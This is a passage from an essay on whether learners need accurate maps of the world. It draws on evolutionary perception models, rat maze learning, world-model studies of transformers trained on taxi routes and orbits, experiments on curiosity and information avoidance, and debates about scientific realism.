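| Salt-seeing frog | R | R | R | G | G | G | G | G | G | G | G |
| Payoff-seeing frog | R | R | R | G | G | G | G | G | R | R | R |

Both frogs do best by laying in green pools, which are worth an average of 12.5 to the salt-seeing frog and 17.6 to the payoff-seeing frog. No other single dividing line would give the salt-seeing frog more than 12.5. The payoff-seeing frog does better even though it can't tell nearly fresh water from very salty water.

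Hoffman and his colleagues simulated the evolution of such perceptions. Each animal began with a random assignment of colours to resources. Animals that collected more payoff tended to have more offspring, which inherited the assignment with occasional mutations. Perceptions that followed payoff replaced those that followed quantity.

Hoffman and his colleagues then proved a general version in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020). They showed that an animal that maximises its expected payoff does better than one that estimates the true state of the world before acting. But their truth-seeking animal picks the most probable state and acts as if it were certain. Suppose a frog senses that one pool has a 40 per cent chance of being at level 6, a 30 per cent chance of being at level 10 and a 30 per cent chance of being at level 11, while a second pool is certainly at level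 4. The truth-seeking frog assumes that the first pool is at level 6 and chooses it, because a payoff of 20 is better than one of 15. But the first pool's expected payoff is only 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 2 = 8.6, which is less than the second pool's 15.

This frog loses because it discards its uncertainty. A frog that kept all three credences and maximised expected utility would choose the second pool, just as the payoff-maximising frog does. So the theorem doesn't count against accurate credences. But it shows that an animal with one unchanging goal can manage without estimating salt levels if it can link what it senses directly to how well its eggs will do.

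In comments published by Leiter Reports (2019), the philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected to the word "truth" in Hoffman's conclusion. He pointed out that the winning animals in the simulations represent payoffs accurately, while the losers represent resources accurately. Whether a pool will hatch a frog's eggs is a fact about the pool and the frog. Cohen's objection is a good one, but the payoff-seeing frog's perception still doesn't carry over to other goals, because the frog learns from a pool's green colour only that the pool is good for eggs.

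### Several goals and one pair of eyes

Berke and colleagues asked what happens when the same frog also needs to eat. Fly larvae are most nutritious in fresh water, so suppose a meal is worth 20 at salt level 1 and 2 less at each further level. The salt-seeing frog looks for a red pool and gets 18 on average. The payoff-seeing frog averages 10 whether it picks a red pool or a green one, so its colours don't help it find food. If the frogs feed as often as they lay eggs, the salt-seeing frog averages 15.25 per choice and the payoff-seeing frog 13.8.

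In 2012, Hoffman and a colleague considered multiple goals but saw no principled reason why having them should favour accurate perception. Berke and colleagues tested this by modifying the earlier simulations. They kept the 11 resources and two colours, and counted a perception as accurate if it preserved order, with every red resource on one side of a cutoff and every green one on the other. Each simulation started with 1,000 agents that assigned colours to resources at random, so about 99 per cent of them had inaccurate perceptions. In each generation, every agent made 100 choices, each under a payoff function picked from a fixed set and revealed to the agents beforehand.

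The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations each for every set size and recorded how often the most common perception at the end was accurate.

| Payoff functions in the set | Simulations won by accurate perception |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Even the 8 per cent with a single goal were mostly accidental. They tended to occur when the best resources lay near one end of the scale, so dividing good from bad also divided more from less.

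The number of goals matters less than how much they differ. In a second set of simulations, agents had only two goals. When the two payoff functions were almost identical, accurate perception won about 10 per cent of the time. It won 91 per cent of the time when the functions overlapped by half, and 100 per cent when they overlapped by a tenth.

The difference from Hoffman's result depends on assuming both that agents have more than one goal and that they can't change how things look to suit their current goal. A frog that saw egg colours when ready to lay and food colours when hungry could do very well with two inaccurate perceptions. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision doesn't work like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. They acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals can affect perception,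 and present their conclusion as conditional on the answer.

They also say the result requires more goals than separate dimensions of perception. If a frog had two independent senses and only two goals, each sense could specialise. A dung beetle with a single use for its ball of dung might fit Hoffman's theory well. The result also requires similar resources to have similar payoffs, since otherwise seeing them in order has no advantage.

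The winning agents' perception was also only roughly accurate. They usually split the 11 resources near the middle, so they could see whether there was more or less of something but not how much. Having a variety of goals still pushed them towards an order that exists in the world. Angelucci et al. reach a similar conclusion about changing environments in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*. In their model, picking up apparently useless information increases an animal's fitness, up to a point, when its surroundings change over time.

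### Rats that learned a maze without food

An individual animal can also learn about a place before it has any use for the knowledge. In 1930, Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik, psychologists at the University of California, put three groups of hungry rats in a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time, another never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onwards.

Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, which plots the results over 17 days, describes a dramatic improvement in the third group on day 12. The regularly fed rats improved steadily, and the rats that never found food made slightly fewer errors as the days went by. Many psychologists at the time held that animals learn only what reward strengthens. If they were right, the third group should have started learning on day 11 and improved gradually, like the regularly fed rats.

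The rats couldn't know about the food on day 11 until they had finished that day's run, so day 12 was the first time they could act on it. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, they did as well that day as the rats that had been fed from the start. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had already learned the layout of the maze but didn't use it until they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

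This is good evidence that an animal can form a map before it has the goal the map will serve, but weaker evidence that the rats had no goal at all while they explored. The unfed rats improved a little, so something may have rewarded them for reaching the end, such as being taken out of the maze. The experiment also didn't test how flexible the rats' knowledge was, because the food was at the end of a route they had already travelled ten times.

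### Changing the rewards or the routes

A harder test changes one part of what a learner knows and checks whether the rest adjusts. Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran such a test on people in 2017, using a task that *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes in three phases. In the first, participants see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. For example, A leads to B, then C, then a reward of 10, while D leads to E, then F, then a reward of 1. Anyone who has learned this should prefer to start at A.

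In the second phase, participants see only the later parts of the sequences, starting from B and E. For some, the rewards have changed places, so C is now worth 1 and F is worth 10. For others, the routes have changed, so B now leads to F and E leads to C, while C is still worth 10 and F 1. In the last phase, everyone chooses between A and D. The right choice is now D for both groups, though nobody has seen A or D since the change.

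A learner who remembered only that A was good and D was bad would get both versions wrong. Programs called model-free learners work roughly this way. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* explains that they learn directly which actions lead to reward, and have to relearn them when the environment changes. Both versions would be equally easy for a learner with a full map, because it could trace each route from the start and look up the reward at the end.

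The people in the study were in between. They switched to D more readily when the rewards had changed than when the routes had, and *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites their difficulty with changed routes as evidence for a third kind of learning. A learner of this kind stores a summary of where each starting point eventually leads, and keeps it separate from the value of each place. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the formula:

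V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

Here R(s′) is the reward at place s′. M(s, s′) is how often the learner expects to visit s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. This table of expected visits is called the successor representation.

If we ignore the discount for later visits, the summary for A contains one visit to C. When the reward at C drops from 10 to 1, the value of A immediately drops to 1. If instead the reward stays at 10 but B starts leading to F, the summary for A still contains the visit to C because the learner hasn't been back to A, so the learner still values A at 10.

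This kind of map carries over well to new rewards and badly to changes in the world. It can still fail with new rewards, because the expected visits depend on the learner's habits. Suppose a baker's boy always turns left at a fork to reach a shop worth 10, and never right to a mill worth 1. If the mill becomes worth 20, his expected visits from the start of the road still include the shop and not the mill, so he values the road at 10 when it is now worth 20. To correct this, he would have to reconsider which way to turn at the fork. A full map avoids this error, but working through every route takes more time and memory.

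### Networks that predict taxi routes

Researchers can train an artificial neural network on a single task and inspect what it learned much more closely than they can with a rat or a person. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was given as a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The networks were transformers, the type used in today's language models, and they learned only to predict the next item in the list, without ever seeing a street map.

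The researchers made three sets of taxi rides between real intersections and trained a network on each. In the first set, taxis took the shortest route. In the second, they took routes that would be shortest if some streets were slower than usual, and in the third they wandered at random. All three networks chose a legal turn almost every time, and the shortest-path network found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

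A high score for legal moves can be misleading, though. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, in which players drop disks until the board is full. A program that chose columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore tested whether the networks treated two rides alike when both had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one such ride is legal after the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-path network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and some that would have needed flyovers.

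They then forced the taxi to make random legal turns. The table gives the percentage of rides that still followed real streets to the destination, for different chances of a forced turn at each step.

| Training rides | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with varying traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

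The shortest-path network was excellent at the task it had learned but nearly useless once one turn in ten was out of its control. The random-walk network performed far better, although it also failed when detours became very frequent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-walk network had a much better map than its behaviour suggested. From the network's internal activity, they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. They could also work out where a legal turn would lead in 89 per cent of cases.

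The network uses this map to navigate. When a taxi was one turn from its destination, Beckmann and colleagues changed the network's internal activity to what it would be at a different intersection, also one turn away. The network then usually chose the turn that would have been right at that other intersection. They also found activity that represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

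The network failed mostly because it lost track of its position on the map. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the right intersection is weak, the pattern for a wrong one can replace it. This happened most on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were very rare in training. Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position and repeated the detour test, this time forcing the turn the network rated least probable. The success rate rose from 63 to 72 per cent.

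So the original conclusion was too harsh about the random-walk network, because a network with a good map can still make errors if it misidentifies its position on that map. But Beckmann and colleagues found much weaker maps in the other two networks. They could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17 per cent in the one with varying traffic.

### Networks that predict orbits

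Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a similar test with planets. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

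They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then gave it a new task, predicting the force on each planet, with some of the true forces as examples. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

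The network's predictions were poor. To find out what law it seemed to follow, the researchers had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different nonsensical formulas. One made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times, so the test could be passed.

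Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of 2025, whose training data certainly included Newton's law. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Within one solar system, the force multiplied by the squared distance is constant, so one example is enough to work out the rest. The models mostly did badly at predicting the other forces. The experiment covered only five solar systems, but it suggests that a learner can know a law and still not recognise where it applies.

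Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the orbit network's failure partly to how its data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network a separate symbol for each. At first, the network represented neighbouring intervals as no more similar than distant ones, and even after training it captured their order only roughly. Without accurate distances, it was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

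Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The networks now predicted orbits well, but what they represented depended on how many past positions they could use. Their internal activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly when they could use 100 positions, and the force almost perfectly when they could use only two.

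The reason is that two recent positions are enough to predict the next one, but only with the help of the force. If Δt is a short interval and a is the acceleration that the force produces, then

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + a × (Δt)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, so it doesn't need to calculate the pull.

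The ellipse-fitting networks also made better long-range predictions, because an error in one position matters less when a network uses many positions. The best predictors therefore didn't have the deepest theory. Their map wasn't false, since the planets did move in ellipses. It was better for predicting a planet's later position, while the force-based map was better for finding the current force on the planet. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based map to cope better with situations unlike those in training, such as a planet that something has knocked off course, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

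### What the old task leaves out

In several of these studies, the learner failed to distinguish things that its original task allowed it to treat alike. The payoff-seeing frog can't tell fresh water from very salty water because they are equally bad for eggs. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they retrained these networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board.

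Such a map can still be a useful start on a new task. Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on which player had more pieces on the board. A transformer that had first learned to predict Othello moves was correct 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that learned the new task from scratch. So a map often transfers partially, depending on how much the new task requires that the old one didn't.

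The taxi networks show that varied goals may not be enough to give a learner a map that carries over to new ones. The shortest-path rides went to destinations all over Manhattan, so in one sense the network trained on them had thousands of goals. But those rides always followed the best route, so they never included recovering from a wrong turn. The random-walk rides covered those situations too, although the taxis in them, like the unfed rats, had hardly any goal.

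The random-walk network also had more data, with 91 million rides compared with 31 million for the varying-traffic network and 2.9 million for the shortest-path network. This could account for some of its advantage. The shortest-path and varying-traffic networks were the same size, so size can't explain the gap between them.

Training can also teach a network distinctions that its task doesn't immediately require. Beckmann and colleagues found that a smaller random-walk network first grouped intersections by which turns were legal there, much as the Othello networks grouped boards, and only later learned to tell apart the intersections within each group. They also examined a same-sized network trained with the method in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which makes a network predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. From this network,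 they could work out where a turn would lead in 95 per cent of cases, compared with 82 per cent for the ordinary one. This fits the idea that a learner gets a more portable map when it has to predict more than its immediate task requires.

Even so, a perfect map made from the Manhattan rides would contain only intersections and compass directions, so it wouldn't help a passenger who wanted to take a quiet street.

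## Experiments on whether people and animals want truth they cannot use

The unrewarded rats in Tolman and Honzik's experiment learned the layout of a maze before they had any use for it, but they had no choice about going in. To find out whether an animal wants knowledge, researchers have to let it choose between knowing and not knowing. A person or animal that wanted knowledge only for control would give up nothing for information that couldn't change what they did. Except in special cases where information lowers expected utility, they would also never refuse free information that could improve a decision.

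### News that changes nothing

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) offered two macaque monkeys information they could not use. On each trial, a monkey chose between two coloured targets on a screen by looking at one. A few seconds later it got either a large drink of water (about a millilitre) or a tiny one (0.04 millilitres), with equal probability whichever colour it chose. While it waited, a shape appeared on the screen. After one colour, a cross meant that the large drink was coming and a wave pattern meant the small one. After the other colour, the same shapes appeared at random, regardless of which drink was coming.

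A monkey that cared only about water would have no reason to prefer either colour. After a few days, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time, and the other chose it almost always.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka ran a second task to test whether the monkeys liked early news because it made the water more enjoyable, for example by giving them time to tense their cheeks and swish it around. In this task, another shape always revealed the size of the drink 1.5 seconds before it came, so the monkeys could prepare equally well after either colour. They still preferred the colour that let them find out sooner. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their preference too.

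The researchers also recorded from 47 nerve cells, probably dopamine-releasing ones, that fire more when a monkey learns it will get more water than it expected. These cells responded more strongly to the informative colour than to the other one, and the difference was greater in the monkey that chose the informative colour more often.

The monkeys lost nothing by choosing the news. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would pay for it, in two experiments with 80 staff and students at the University of Melbourne. Each trial was a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing, with equal probability. Before learning the result, participants watched five cards turn over one by one. They could choose a set in which mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards a loss, or a set in which the colours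 were unrelated to the result. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which the researchers deducted only if the participant won. Participants knew that their choice couldn't affect the result.

At a price of 5 cents, choosing the informative cards lowers a person's expected winnings from 0.5 × 20 = 10 cents to 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 cents. Across all four prices, participants chose these cards on 44 per cent of trials in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second. This cost them 2.87 and 2.75 per cent of their available winnings, about a quarter of what they would have lost by choosing the informative cards every time. They chose the informative cards less often as the price rose, and some people chose them far more often than others.

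In the first experiment, a model in which waiting in uncertainty was unpleasant fitted the choices much better than one that gave the news no value and allowed for random errors, such as pressing the wrong key. This held even when the researchers left out the trials with free news. Participants might also have bought news because it gave them something more interesting to watch. To keep them watching both sets of cards, the researchers sometimes replaced a card with a white X and fined participants a dollar for not responding to it, but they acknowledge that this doesn't fully rule out boredom.

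People will also accept pain or effort in exchange for news they can't use. In *When knowledge hurts* (2023), participants could receive a painful stimulus in exchange for early news of a coin flip that they couldn't influence, and they accepted even strong pain in nearly half of the trials. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* (2021) describes a similar lottery in which participants could exert effort to get early news. According to *The availability of non-instrumental information increases risky decision-making* (2023), people gamble more when they can get early news of the outcome, even though they can't use it.

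### Pleasure and relief

The monkeys may have enjoyed looking forward to a large drink. Suppose a monkey's pleasure while it waits is 6 if it knows the large drink is coming, 0 if it knows the small one is coming, and 2 if it doesn't know. Early news then raises its average pleasure from 2 to 3. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* (2016) develops a theory of this kind, in which the pleasure of anticipation also depends on how the news compares with what the animal expected. The theory accounts for a later experiment in which monkeys most preferred a target that always led to news, then one that did so half the time, then one that never did.

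However, Bennett and colleagues mention an earlier finding that people prefer early to late news about an electric shock they can't avoid. Few people look forward to a shock, so relief from uncertainty explains this preference better. It could also explain the lottery results, although they point out that choices alone can't distinguish a dislike of uncertainty from a liking for information. Both may matter. *People adaptively use information to improve their internal states and external outcomes* (2022) argues that people seek information to feel better as well as to make better decisions.

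The monkeys and people in these experiments could have looked at the same kinds of shapes or cards without giving anything up, but they preferred the ones that indicated what was going to happen. This suggests that they wanted the truth and not just a feeling. They may have enjoyed learning it, but someone who enjoys hearing a song still wants to hear the song. The case that they only wanted a feeling would be stronger if people were just as happy with a comforting falsehood, which these experiments didn't offer them.

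### Curiosity as a rule of thumb

Another explanation is that wanting to know things is useful in the long run, even though it cost Bennett's participants money. Outside a laboratory, it is often impossible to calculate in advance what a piece of information will be worth. A fisherman who notices the colour of the water every morning doesn't know which mornings will matter. Bennett and colleagues suggest that a general liking for information encourages people to explore in such situations. They think the best level of curiosity depends on the environment. Strong curiosity should help when exploring takes few resources and much is uncertain, and it should do harm when exploring takes many resources.

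More specifically, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that liking informative cues helps an animal learn. An animal learns faster if a cue shows it immediately whether an action has worked, because it doesn't have to wait for the reward itself. An animal that likes such cues will look for places where they are common, and so will learn more. The researchers note that the standard computer models of this kind of learning depend on informative cues but include no drive to seek them.

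Neither experiment tested whether curious individuals do better over a lifetime. The model by Angelucci and colleagues gives some support to the idea that they do, because in it apparently useless information raises an animal's fitness when its surroundings change.

What we want can differ from the reason we evolved to want it. We probably enjoy sweet fruit because sugar gave our ancestors energy, but a child who asks for a plum isn't asking for energy. Similarly, even if curiosity evolved because it helped our ancestors control their surroundings, as critics can argue, a child who turns over stones on a beach wants to see what is underneath them.

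### Declining a genetic test

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited disease that gradually damages movement, thinking and behaviour. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and a test can show with near certainty whether someone will develop the disease. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016) estimate in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* that only 17.4 per cent of adults at this level of risk in the United Kingdom took the test between 1994 and 2014.

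Doctors can do little with the result. According to ICER's *Ifezuntrigene Inilparvovec (AMT-130) for Huntington's Disease* (2026), a document from an American institute that evaluates treatments, the only drugs specifically for the disease treat the involuntary movements it causes. But the result can change other decisions. Clinics recorded reasons for about half of the people who took the test, and each person could give more than one. Among these people, 58 per cent mentioned planning for the future and 23 per cent mentioned decisions about having children. The most common reason, which 71 per cent gave, was to reduce uncertainty.

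Not everyone who went untested had refused the test. Baig and colleagues point out that some people don't know that a relative has the disease and others can't easily get to a clinic. Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025) studied avoidance itself in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*. They combined data on 564,497 people in 25 countries and estimated that 30 per cent avoided medical information or were likely to.

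| Condition | Avoided information or were likely to | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24% | 13–36% |
| Cancer | 29% | 23–35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25–39% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26–55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2–81% |

People seem to avoid news less when they can act on it, as one would expect if they wanted it to help them control what happens. However, the intervals overlap, and the one for Alzheimer's disease is so wide because only three studies covered it. About a quarter of people would rather not know about diabetes even though early treatment helps, which is harder to reconcile with wanting news for control.

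Some people who avoid information about their health may have practical reasons. Offer and colleagues found more avoidance among people who distrusted the medical system or feared stigma. Someone who distrusts doctors will expect information from them to be less useful, and someone who fears stigma expects other people to react badly to the result. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* (2025) describes avoidance as "not necessarily irrational". But such reasons don't cover every case. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (2026) lists fear of a bad result among the reasons people give for declining the Huntington's test.

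A new treatment for Huntington's disease may soon provide a better way to check the prediction. In 2025, The Medicine Maker, a trade magazine, reported on a trial of the gene therapy AMT-130. Twelve patients had received a high dose three years earlier, and their disease had progressed about 75 per cent less than that of similar untreated patients. If the therapy works and becomes widely available, a positive genetic test will be much more useful. People who now decline testing because they can't act on the result should then start getting tested, while those who can't bear the news may still refuse.

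### Choosing not to know about harm

People also avoid information about how their actions affect others. In an experiment Dana, Weber and Kuang published in 2007, a player could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5 (payoffs from the Marginal Revolution blog post *Moral Wiggle Room*, 2006). Most players who knew these payoffs chose the equal split.

In the hidden version of the game, a coin toss has already decided which of two sets of payoffs applies. Players know what they will get, and they can find out what the stranger will get by clicking a button, which is free.

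| Player's choice | Stranger's payoff if interests conflict | Stranger's payoff if interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Take $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Take $5 | $5 | $1 |

A player who cares only about her own money has no use for the information. Suppose instead that a player values each dollar for the stranger half as much as a dollar for herself. If she doesn't look, taking $6 is worth 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.5 to her on average, and taking $5 is worth 6.5, so she takes $6. If she looks, she can take $5 when their interests conflict, which is worth 7.5, and $6 when they agree, which is worth 8.5. Looking is therefore worth 8 on average, so she should click the button.

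Many of Dana, Weber and Kuang's players didn't click to see how their choice would affect the other player, and generosity fell. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed this in a double-blind experiment, which makes it less likely that players were just trying to look good to the researchers. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in such games. It found that 40 per cent avoided the information, and that people made altruistic choices 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid it than when researchers gave it to them. The rate of avoidance depends heavily on how researchers present the choice, and in some versions of the game more than three quarters of players look.

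Some players who don't look may just be selfish, but selfishness can't explain the fall in sharing. Those who would share if they knew, but prefer not to find out, seem to want an excuse not to share. Vu suggests that moralising about a decision encourages this, because it threatens people's image of themselves. Marginal Revolution describes another version with no hidden information, in which the unequal split happens only if two players both choose it. Each is much more likely to choose it than a player who decides alone, presumably because neither is fully to blame.

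People who avoid the information know less and have less control over what happens to the stranger. Avoiding it lets them take the extra dollar and still think of themselves as decent people. Their behaviour is evidence against the idea that people always want control, but it isn't evidence that they love truth.

### What motives can settle

People who pay to learn the result of a lottery a few seconds early gain no power over it, so human inquiry does not seek only power. A critic could reply that control over one's own feelings is also a kind of power. But then both paying to end suspense and refusing a test to preserve hope would count as seeking power. Hardly any behavior could count against a claim that broad, and it would have little to do with the mastery of nature that Horkheimer and Adorno had in mind.

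These experiments don't count against the weaker claim that people often seek knowledge for the sake of power. The information was also always about the participants' own rewards, and participants in *When knowledge hurts* wanted it more when more money was at stake. Wanting to know what is about to happen to oneself is different from wanting to know how many hairs Julius Caesar had, even if neither is useful to know.

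Facts about motives also don't settle what rationality requires. Under expected utility theory, people can value anything, including knowing sooner. Paying 5 cents out of a possible win lowers a participant's expected winnings by 2.5 cents, which is reasonable if early news is worth more than that to her. Someone who places no value on early news and never pays is also rational under the theory.

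The rules for belief don't depend on how many people follow them. Suppose a healthy woman of 37, whose mother has Huntington's disease, decides not to take the test. She had an even chance of inheriting the gene, but each year without symptoms makes it a little less likely that she did. In Baig and colleagues' study of people at this risk, 45 per cent tested positive, so her credence that she has the gene should be about 0.45. If she prefers not to know, she can reasonably keep her credence there for the rest of her thirties. If she persuades herself for comfort that the chance is only 5 per cent, her belief is irrational, even if most people in her position would do the same.

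## Cases from the history of science: successful predictions from false theories

People who want the truth for its own sake still have to judge whether they have found it, and often they can only check whether their predictions come true. Several theories made impressively accurate predictions before scientists rejected their picture of the world. A simple first case is a tide table, which predicts well but describes almost nothing about the sea.

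### What a tide table leaves out

The Moon and Sun raise the tides, and their positions relative to the Earth change in regular cycles. NOAA's *What are Harmonic Constituents?*, a guide from the American ocean agency, represents the effect of each cycle as a cosine curve and adds the curves together. If we leave out some small yearly corrections, the height of the water at time t is

h(t) = H₀ + Σ Hᵢ cos(aᵢt − κᵢ)

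Here H₀ is the average level, aᵢ is the speed of a cycle, Hᵢ is how far that cycle raises the water, and κᵢ sets the times of its peaks. NOAA uses 37 of these terms. The Moon's main term peaks twice every 24 hours and 50 minutes, and the Sun's twice every 24 hours. If they raise the water by 1.5 and 0.5 metres, high water is 2 metres above average when their peaks coincide, and 1 metre above about a week later, when the Moon's peaks coincide with the Sun's troughs.

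Astronomy supplies the speeds, which are the same for every port. The heights and timings have to come from water-level records at the port itself. Table-makers need at least 30 days of records, and a full year to observe all 37 terms directly. According to the *Coastal Engineering Manual*, they usually choose the values by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors.

The fitted numbers include the effects of the local coast and seabed without describing either, so the table is very accurate at its own port but unreliable at another. LibreTexts' *Tide Prediction* notes that the physical theory of tides gives good approximations, but not good enough for sailors in complicated bays and estuaries. A curve fitted to old records is therefore more useful to the fisherman than an explanation of why the water moves.

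The table also goes wrong if someone changes the harbour. In a deeper channel, the incoming tide loses less energy to friction with the bottom, so the tidal range can grow. Ralston and colleagues (2019) found that the tidal range in the upper Hudson River has more than doubled in 150 years, largely for this reason. Talke, Familkhalili and Jay (2021) report that the range at Jacksonville, Florida, has doubled since the 1890s. Suppose the range also doubled in our harbour, and a boat lies in a side creek with 2.5 metres of water at average level. The old table would predict half a metre of water there at the lowest tides, but the boat would be sitting on mud.

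Table-makers can collect new records after the dredging and fit the numbers again, but this doesn't help a villager who has to vote on whether to dredge the bar. Their formula has no term for the depth of the channel, so she needs a model that includes depth and friction. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Talke and others built one for Jamaica Bay in New York and used it to estimate that making the channel shallower again would reduce both tides and storm surges. Predicting what will happen if nothing changes takes less knowledge than predicting the effect of an intervention. But even a model that predicts the effect of an intervention needn't be true at every level. Engineers' models treat water as a continuous fluid, although it consists of molecules.

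### Miracles and rejected theories

In the 1970s, before he defined truth as idealised rational acceptability, Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Many scientific realists rely on this argument. Sankey explains that Alan Musgrave limits it to theories that correctly predict facts not used to construct them. A tide table hardly qualifies, since it only extends a pattern fitted to past tides at the same port.

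The American philosopher Larry Laudan replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) with a list of a dozen theories that were once successful but whose central objects, we now think, don't exist. These objects include the crystal spheres thought to carry the planets, the fluid called caloric that was supposed to be heat, and the ether, a medium thought to fill space and carry light. Laudan said that for every successful theory whose objects are real, one could find half a dozen once-successful theories whose objects are not.

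People had drawn a similar lesson in Paris in the 1890s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, the critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared science partly bankrupt, and others concluded from its discarded theories that we could use it to predict but not to learn what the world is like. The mathematician Henri Poincaré answered in 1900 that when a theory is discarded, the relations that its equations express survive. Philosophers now call this view structural realism.

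The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann thought that more than a theory's equations could survive when the theory was replaced. He defended atoms against colleagues who wanted to keep the equations and drop the hypotheses behind them, and he pointed out that equations had historically been no safer than hypotheses. Within about a decade, experiments had convinced most of the doubters that atoms exist. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos later developed selective realism, a view closer to Boltzmann's. They hold that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that helped to produce it, and that these parts have tended to last.

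Laudan objected to this kind of defence. Realists, unlike people who care only about observations, think evidence also supports a theory's deepest claims. If tests support only some parts of a theory, even a very successful one may be wrong about what realists most wanted to know.

### Ptolemy and Copernicus

Ptolemy, who wrote in the second century, put a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe. In his system, each outer planet travels round a small circle, the epicycle, while the centre of that circle travels round a larger one. Nicolaus Copernicus argued in 1543 that the Earth and the planets go round the Sun. The two systems can agree on where a planet appears in the sky. If P is the planet's position relative to the Sun and E is the Earth's, we see the planet in the direction of

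P − E

For an outer planet, Ptolemy's large circle corresponds to P and his epicycle to −E, so the epicycle represents the Earth's orbit. Doubling the size of both circles doesn't change the direction in which we see the planet, so Ptolemy could choose a different scale for every planet. Copernicus had to use the same E for all of them, which fixed the relative sizes of all the orbits.

Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, argues that this unity attracted Copernicus, and that no failure of prediction forced him to seek a new system. Gingerich recalculated the tables astronomers used at the time and found only Ptolemy's original scheme, with one epicycle for each outer planet. This contradicts the popular story that astronomers had piled epicycles on epicycles to keep Ptolemy's system working. For motion along the zodiac, Copernicus needed 18 circles,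 three more than Ptolemy. Gingerich also compared printed predictions from both systems with modern calculations of where the planets had been. In both, the error for Mars sometimes reached about 5°, ten times the width of the full Moon.

*Ptolemy versus Copernicus*, published in the journal *Inference*, disputes the view that Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems predicted equally well. It collects 499 comparisons from the notebooks of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who checked both systems' predictions against his own observations between 1564 and 1601.

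| | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer |
|---|---|---|---|
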